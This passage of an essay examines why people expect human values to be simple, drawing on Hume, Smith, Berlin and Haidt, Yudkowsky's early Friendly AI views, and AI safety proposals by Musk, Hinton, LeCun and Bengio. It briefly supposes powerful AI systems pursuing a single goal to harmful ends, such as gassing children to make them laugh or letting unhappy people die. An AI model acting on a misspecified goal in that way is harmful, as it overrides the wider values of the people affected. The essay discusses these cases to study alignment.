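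He also didn't think intelligence was enough. He wrote that an AI without a conscience would be "a superhuman psychopath", and expected somebody to build one. He hoped people would give machines a moral sense at the start and that intelligence would help preserve and improve it. In a 2006 lecture, he said it was reasonable to expect that within fifty years AIs would be the only really moral creatures, and that people would learn their morals from them.

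Hall didn't think morality was simple either. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he compared moral codes to the grammars of languages, which children learn without being able to state the rules. He said people's moral sense was more sophisticated than any simple set of rules anyone had produced. He judged moral codes by how well they helped a society prosper and spread. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss objected that Hall hadn't clearly defined or justified this underlying goal, which Voss called "group dynamism".

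### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky trusted intelligence even more than Hall did, as he described in a series of blog posts in 2008, including "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". He reasoned that if life has a purpose, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it, and that if life has no purpose, nothing matters, so building one would do no harm. He concluded that people should build one as soon as possible.

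In "That Tiny Note of Discord", he recalls starting to wonder what a machine should do if there was no purpose for it to find. He thought of this as planning for an unlikely case, but it forced him to consider how anyone could give a machine good goals. He then defended his old view for years while conceding one small point after another. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he writes that his original plan could have destroyed the world if it had worked.

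*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a technical report from the middle of this period, contains both views. Yudkowsky says that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He imagines a country where politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so a good machine could settle the argument by finding out which side is safer. This suggests that at least some moral disagreements are disagreements about facts. But he also says that people use complicated mental machinery to judge what is friendly, and that he wrote his short summary of friendliness for human readers, not for a machine.

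By 2006 he no longer held the ideas in that report, and he told Hibbard that it was a legitimate example of what not to do. In a later post, reproduced on Read the Sequences, he warned readers not to expect human morality to fit into a simple utility function.

This is unusually good evidence about how someone can overlook the problem, because Yudkowsky could report his own reasoning as well as what he had published. But he was writing years later, as the best-known defender of the opposite view. He had also expected a machine to find the right goal by itself, which isn't quite the same mistake as believing that values are simple.

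### Truth, curiosity and maternal instinct

People have continued to propose that a single drive would make AI safe. In April 2023 the businessman Elon Musk told Fox News that he planned to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe. He said this might be the best path to safety, since such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". When he launched his company xAI that July, he again said that a curious AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them.

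Musk offered curiosity as the best approach to safety he could think of, not as a full account of what is good. Scott Alexander replied in "Contra the xAI Alignment Plan" (2023) that a superintelligence looking for interesting things might not find happy human lives the most interesting use of its resources. Being interesting is also poor protection, since biologists find fruit flies fascinating and still kill enormous numbers of them.

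By late 2025 Musk had expanded his proposal from one drive to three. In an interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, he said the most important things for AI were truth, beauty and curiosity. Adding beauty makes the proposal harder to specify, since a machine would need to know what people find beautiful. None of the three directly requires a machine to care whether people suffer.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people should instead give AI something like a maternal instinct. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He called AI with a maternal instinct the only good outcome, but admitted he didn't know how to bring it about. He therefore presented the instinct as necessary,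 and perhaps as enough for people to survive, but not as everything worth wanting.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed at the same conference and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Maternal care could leave these out, because a loving mother may still make decisions for a child who is old enough to make her own. Hibbard had noticed a similar problem in 2001. He worried that a machine that loved people might insist on their company, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it.

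Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, was more sympathetic to Hinton's proposal. He wrote that AI systems should have built-in drives, the two most important being obedience to humans and empathy. He also wanted many simpler rules, such as not running people over. LeCun therefore proposed several values rather than one, and Hinton may have too, since "maternal instinct" covers feeding, protecting, teaching and eventually letting go.

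The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed training a "Scientist AI" only to understand, explain and predict, like an idealised scientist with no interests of its own. This resembles Musk's proposal, but Musk hoped that an AI pursuing knowledge would choose to keep people around, whereas Bengio wants a system that doesn't pursue anything in the world. He isn't claiming that knowledge is the only good, because people would still have to decide what to do with the system's answers.

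### How critics find their examples

Most of these examples come from critics who were looking for mistakes. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had picked him because his editors wanted quotations from particular people, and most of the people Yudkowsky disagreed with had made their arguments in conversation or on email lists. Yudkowsky had read Hibbard's book online and then searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage that made the same point. Hibbard became a standard example partly because he had published his idea in a form that was easy to cite.

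Choosing examples this way can also distort them, because a critic who wants to illustrate a mistake has little reason to mention Hibbard's warning about average happiness, the hot bath in Schmidhuber's paper or Hall's comparison of morality with grammar. Of the thinkers discussed here, only Bentham and Harris clearly offered a single value as enough for all of ethics, and Harris left the content of that value open.

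The cases show that intelligent people sometimes propose a single aim without noticing what a powerful machine might do with it, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the people who avoided the mistake. To estimate that, researchers could ask a random sample of philosophers and AI researchers what goal they would give a very powerful machine, and count how many named only one thing. They would also need to ask whether each person thought that goal was enough, since someone who answers "happiness" may have a list as long as Frankena's in mind.

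## Explanations for the expectation of simplicity

A survey like that would show how many people settle on one value, but not why. Writers since the eighteenth century have suggested causes, from a love of tidy theories to gaps in what people imagine. These causes could operate alongside the feeling that goodness is a simple property. Most of the explanations began as remarks about opponents, so it helps to ask what each one predicts.

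### The love of simple principles

Some philosophers in Hume's day held that every affection is really self-love. They accepted that a woman may sincerely care about her friend, but said she is unknowingly seeking her own satisfaction. In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, Hume replied that every attempt to prove this had failed. He thought the attempts came from a "love of simplicity, which has been the source of much false reasoning". One of his counterexamples is a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. He asks what interest of her own she could have had in view.

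Hume thought that hidden and surprising causes often turn out to be the real ones in physics, but he expected the obvious explanation of a feeling to be right, because subtle reasoning is too weak to produce strong feelings. He compared such reasoning to the tiny springs of a watch, which could not move a loaded wagon. His view seems too confident, since the choice blindness experiments suggest that people can be wrong about why they chose something. But Hume allowed that vanity hides some motives, and denied only that a motive could be hidden because it was too intricate to notice.

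Hume also argued that the theory with more motives is the simpler one. Eating is pleasant because people are hungry first, and praise is pleasant only to someone who already wants to be admired. Self-love therefore depends on other desires, and a desire for a friend's happiness could be one of them. The theory that self-love explains everything has fewer basic motives but needs a complicated explanation for each kind act. According to *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020), Hume had earlier relied on such explanations himself.

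Adam Smith, the Scottish economist and philosopher, gave a similar explanation in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He was criticizing the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that people ultimately want only bodily pleasure and freedom from bodily pain. Smith wrote that everyone likes to explain things from as few principles as possible, and that philosophers especially like doing so because it shows off their ingenuity. Epicurus had also explained the material world by the shape, motion and arrangement of atoms, and Smith supposed that Epicurus got the same satisfaction from both theories.

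If Smith is right, people who look for one principle in science should tend to look for one in ethics. Schmidhuber, with his drive to compress, fits this pattern. Yudkowsky doesn't, because he thinks finding out the truth has a compact core but value doesn't.

Smith also suggested that ordinary life encourages the expectation. Honest and temperate people usually do well, so an observer will find that virtue and self-interest nearly always call for the same conduct. People who want to persuade others to behave will also stress the benefits, since self-interest may move those who don't care about virtue. This explains well how a careful observer could mistake one good for the source of another. If it is right, people should lose confidence in a single value when they consider cases where someone has one good without the other, as many do with the experience machine.

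By contrast, Smith's teacher Francis Hutcheson derived all virtue from benevolence. His evidence was that people admire an act less when they learn that the person hoped for a reward, and admire a selfish-looking act more when they learn that the motive was kind. He concluded that self-love could never be virtuous. One philosopher thus traced the virtues to concern for oneself and another to concern for other people, and both could cite many cases, which suggests that it is easy to find a principle that fits many cases.

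In "The Sceptic", Hume gave a further reason why thinkers reduce happiness to one thing. He thought that nearly everyone has a ruling passion and finds it hard to believe that something he is indifferent to could delight anyone else. If he was right, a thinker's single value should match his own main interest. Curiosity and compression, for example, seem natural choices for people who work on learning machines. But a ruling passion doesn't explain very well why pleasure is the most common proposal, since nearly everyone likes pleasure.

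In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume admits that moralists have sometimes gone too far in their "passion for some one general principle", but he excuses them for expecting to find some general principles. He says it would be rasher to give up the search than to hold even the boldest theory. His model is astronomy, where people had long described how the planets move before somebody found the laws behind the motion.

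### Whether Occam's razor applies to values

Ross's own objection, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, was that a moral theory's fit with the facts matters more than its simplicity. He was replying to two views about duties that conflict. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises allow no exceptions for the sake of duties such as relieving distress. Moore and the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible.

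The facts Ross had in mind were the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* explains that he treated these convictions as the data of ethics, much as a scientist treats what people see and hear. It contrasts him with the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted moral theory to correct common sense as well as organize it. Sidgwick has a point, because scientists do discard observations when they have reason to think an instrument was faulty. But they need a better reason than that the observation conflicts with a neat theory.

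Occam's razor helps people decide which theory to believe. A desire isn't a theory, so it can't be more or less likely to be true. Someone who likes both tea and coffee doesn't become more accurate by giving up coffee. A scientist who is used to cutting unnecessary parts out of her theories may feel that she should do the same to her values, even though Occam's razor doesn't apply to them.

The razor does apply to beliefs about what somebody wants. Suppose one theory says that Ana has a single motive, and gives a probability of 0.6 to each choice she actually makes. Another says she has five motives. It takes 40 more bits to write down, but it gives each of her choices a probability of 0.9. A standard version of Occam's razor halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit, so the longer theory starts out about a trillion times less likely. Each choice then multiplies its odds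 by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Since

1.5^69 > 2^40,

it is ahead after 69 choices. Ana makes that many in a week. The example assumes that an observer can already tell what Ana wants from the mistakes she makes, which is difficult, but it shows how quickly evidence can overcome a preference for the shorter theory.

Moral realists can reply, much as Ord argues, that a moral theory is a belief about the facts, so simplicity should count in its favour. This seems right but incomplete. Arbital similarly concedes that nobody can definitely establish the complexity thesis without settling on a theory of what moral claims mean, such as one based on reflective equilibrium.

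How much simplicity should count in favour of a moral theory is a separate question. Physicists trust simple theories partly because such theories have often predicted things nobody had yet observed. Simple moral theories have a much thinner record of success. Bentham argued from the importance of pleasure and pain that people should care about the suffering of animals, and that the law shouldn't punish sex between men. Many people who aren't utilitarians now agree. His principle corrected some common judgements, which is some evidence that simple principles can lead to moral knowledge. It is weaker evidence that pleasure is the only good, because a pluralist who thinks suffering is one bad thing among several could have reached the same conclusions.

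### When people prefer simple explanations

Psychologists have tested how strongly people prefer simple explanations. In a 2007 paper, Tania Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose aliens with two symptoms. One invented disease caused both symptoms, while two others caused one each. All else being equal, people preferred the single disease. They still tended to prefer it when the two diseases together were somewhat more likely, and they needed disproportionate evidence to switch.

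Suppose one alien in a thousand has the single disease, and one in ten has each of the other two. If the other two are independent, one alien in a hundred has both, so the pair is ten times as likely as the single disease. A doctor who chose the explanation with fewer causes would usually get the diagnosis wrong. Lombrozo also found that people could overcome the preference for fewer causes when the probabilities clearly favoured the more complicated explanation.

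Later experiments suggest that the preference for simple explanations depends on what is being explained. Samuel Johnson, J. J. Valenti and Frank Keil reported in 2019 that it was stronger for physical systems than for social ones. People treated simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fitted the evidence well. In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues had people rate everyday explanations from online forums. Simplicity didn't predict which ones people liked, and they preferred explanations with more causes.

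These results fit Hume's contrast between physics and the mind quite well. A general human preference for simplicity is therefore a poor explanation of why some people expect values to be simple, because most people seem to relax that preference when they think about other people. The explanation would work better for those who carry the habits of physics into ethics, but the experiments didn't compare physicists with anyone else. They also asked participants about causes, not about how many things are worth wanting.

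### The assumption that values fit together

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin blamed a different assumption, that every real question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he traces this belief from Plato to the Enlightenment. Newton's success convinced many eighteenth-century thinkers that the methods of science would soon answer questions about how to live. Since one truth can't contradict another, they expected that the true values couldn't conflict either.

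Isaiah Berlin thought it was wrong to expect human values to be simple. He argued that perfect justice leaves no room for mercy, and that complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs. He thought these conflicts come from the values themselves, so no amount of knowledge would remove them.

Even if values are real, the fact that truths can't contradict each other doesn't show that values can't conflict. Mercy and justice can both be good even if people can't have as much of both as they would like. The conflict is between two things people want to do. Similarly, a man can be right that both of his sisters' weddings are worth attending even though they fall on the same day.

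Berlin's account explains why people expect values to be harmonious, which is different from expecting them to be simple. The pieces of a ten-thousand-piece jigsaw puzzle fit together perfectly, but the puzzle still takes a long time to describe. Someone who expects all values to agree has less need for a single master value, because there would be no conflicts for it to settle. Plato assumed harmony long before modern science, so admiration for science can't be the only cause of the assumption. The effect of that admiration also depends on the science. A thinker who takes biology as a model will have seen many untidy mechanisms that happen to work, and so has less reason to expect simplicity.

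### Systematising minds

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggests that some people's minds are suited to building simple moral theories. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he uses Simon Baron-Cohen's distinction between empathising, the drive to understand and respond to other people's feelings, and systematising, the drive to find the rules that govern a system. Haidt thinks Bentham was extremely high in systematising and low in empathising, and that Kant may have been too, though he admits the evidence about Kant is weaker. Bentham based ethics on the balance of pleasure and pain, and Kant on a rule that any rational being could follow. Haidt prefers Hume's approach, which began with the variety of things people approve of.

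Two long-dead philosophers provide very little evidence, and Haidt chose them because they fit. A better test is whether people who systematise more, or who reason more analytically, give more utilitarian answers to moral problems. Researchers usually test this with sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. In eight studies published in 2021, Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found that people who were better at reasoning, or more inclined to deliberate, tended to favour saving the larger number.

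Links of this kind are generally modest. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that thinking style accounted for only 4% of the variation in people's answers. The evidence about autism, which Baron-Cohen associates with strong systematising, also doesn't match what Haidt's portrait of Bentham would suggest. A 2016 study, also led by Patil, found that autistic adults answered such dilemmas much as other people did. Once the researchers controlled for how well people could identify their own emotions, people with more autistic traits gave fewer utilitarian answers.

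The dilemmas are also a poor measure of what Haidt wants to explain. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and their colleagues have shown that willingness to sacrifice one person is only weakly related to the other main part of utilitarianism, equal concern for everybody's good. Neither attitude implies a single value. Someone who values both friendship and ambition could sacrifice one person to save five because five people have more of each. A direct test would ask people how many things are good in themselves and compare their answers with their systematising scores, but researchers don't seem to have done this.

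### Plans that never come to mind

According to Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), people often first react to the problem of giving a powerful machine good goals by proposing a simple design that is supposed to be enough. He suggested that such designs look adequate because people check them by imagining what the machine would do, and they imagine only plans they would already find acceptable.

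Suppose somebody proposes that a machine should make children laugh as much as possible. She pictures clowns, puppies and better jokes, but not a gas that causes constant laughter, because she only looks for things she might be willing to do. Because of her other values, she excludes the gas before she is aware of considering anything. She then concludes that laughter is a good enough goal, although her affection for children did much to limit the options she considered. The machine would search without that affection, so it would not exclude the gas for the same reason.

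This is the most testable of the explanations, and psychologists have found evidence for something close to it. In 2017, Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman asked people whether various actions were possible. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral or irrational actions impossible. In 2020, Adam Bear and colleagues found that the first quantities people think of, when asked about everyday behaviour, reflect what they consider ideal as well as what they consider normal. Values therefore seem to influence which possibilities come to mind.

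The participants were mostly thinking about human behaviour, though, and people can get better at imagining what a machine might do. Hibbard, for example, foresaw that a machine might raise average happiness by letting unhappy people die, but took more than a decade to see that it might alter everyone instead. This suggests that practice fills only some of the gaps in what people imagine.

Hidden search explains why people are satisfied with an incomplete description of human values, but not why the description they start with is so short. Someone who had listed forty values would find it just as hard to notice the forty-first. The shortness needs another explanation, such as the love of simplicity.

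### Attachment to one great principle

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky says he keeps meeting people who think they have found an amazingly simple goal for a superintelligence. He attributes this to people becoming attached to an idea and then defending it. He accepts part of the blame because he had used the word "supergoal" for a machine's basic goal. He meant only that other goals derive from it, but some people took the word as an invitation to look for the greatest goal of all. He recommends a psychologist's advice to discuss a problem thoroughly before suggesting any solutions.

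One of Yudkowsky's examples is a person who wants a machine to maximise complexity. Asked about a mother's love for her children, this person replies that the machine will encourage it because the relationship is very complicated. Yudkowsky finds two faults with this answer. First, the person stopped looking as soon as the answer was pleasant, while a machine maximising complexity would keep searching for anything more complex than a family. Second, the reasoning is backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it is complex, and would lose interest in it if it became simpler. The person in the example instead recommends complexity because it leads to love, which shows that he cares about love.

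*[SEQ RERUN] Fake Utility Functions* summarizes the essay as saying that people smuggle in their other preferences when they choose which acts to justify by the principle. Musk's case for curiosity fits this pattern. He recommends it because he thinks a curious machine would keep people alive, which suggests that he wants people alive for reasons other than curiosity.

The direction of an argument doesn't always show what the person making it cares about. A physicist can defend the law of gravity by showing that it predicts the tides, even if she doesn't care only about tides. Similarly, a philosopher can test a principle by checking whether it supports judgements that people already trust, which is how anyone reaches reflective equilibrium. Stopping the test early is a more serious fault, because a fair test has to include the cases where the principle might give a terrible answer.

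Bentham also passes Yudkowsky's test. He said that friendship and a good name are valuable because of the pleasure they bring, and he would have given up either if it brought none. So the essay explains some hasty proposals about machines much better than it explains the views of a committed hedonist.

One reader of the essay thought that trying to compress one's morality was a useful exercise. He would write down as few values as possible and look for where they didn't match what he thought. Often, though not always, he decided that his morality, rather than the list, needed to change. This is a reasonable way to use a simple principle, since it requires looking for the failures. It also shows how reflection could make one person's values simpler without tricks or self-deception.

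### Explaining opponents away

None of these causes shows that values are complex. Someone who believes his train leaves at noon because he likes round numbers may still be right. Haidt makes this point about his own theory, warning that it would be a mistake to reject utilitarianism because of what Bentham was like. An explanation counts against a belief only if it shows that the person would have held it whether or not it was true. Even then, it is a reason to discount that person's testimony, not any arguments for the belief.

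Explanations of this sort can also protect the views of the people who give them. In the discussion of *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, some participants suggested reasons to discount the many philosophers who accept moral realism. Another participant asked what would stop them from discounting experts on any subject in the same way, and was told that people need a general ability to avoid unjustified confidence. That is true, but it is little help to someone who can't tell whether they have that ability.

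In the same discussion, a participant who looked through the 2009 PhilPapers results reported that philosophers of science leaned less towards moral realism than other philosophers, as did philosophers who think everything is physical. If familiarity with science goes with anti-realism, realism is an unlikely reason for scientific thinkers in particular to expect a simple morality. It could still explain individual cases, such as the young Yudkowsky's. Philosophers of science are also a different group from computer scientists, whose views on metaethics the survey didn't cover.

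People who believe that human values are complex may be biased too. People get attached to their values, so a theory that treats every one of them as essential is comfortable. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to check for this kind of bias. In this test, someone who thinks it would be bad to have less of something also considers whether it would be good to have more. If she rejects both changes, she should explain why the present amount is best.

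Applied to values, the test is to ask a woman who would hate to lose her love of adventure whether she would like to gain a new ultimate value, such as caring about the symmetry of gravel for its own sake. She would probably refuse both changes. This looks like a bias towards her present values, but she can explain that she judges each change by what she cares about now, which includes adventure and not gravel. Her explanation is a good answer to the question of what she wants, but not to the question of what is good regardless of anyone's attitudes, because someone whose values were badly mistaken could say the same.

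In a 2016 online discussion, *Rationality Reading Group*, readers argued about whether "too simple" is a fair objection to a moral theory. One said it was more useful to take the simple theory seriously and find its specific error, because people would learn from it. Another replied that human values come from millions of years of accidents, and that many clever people have already looked for a simple account without success. He thought this justified rejecting very simple proposals in advance, though he admitted that doing so would mean missing the right one if it exists. Looking for the specific error takes longer, but it can persuade the proposer, as it did with Hibbard.
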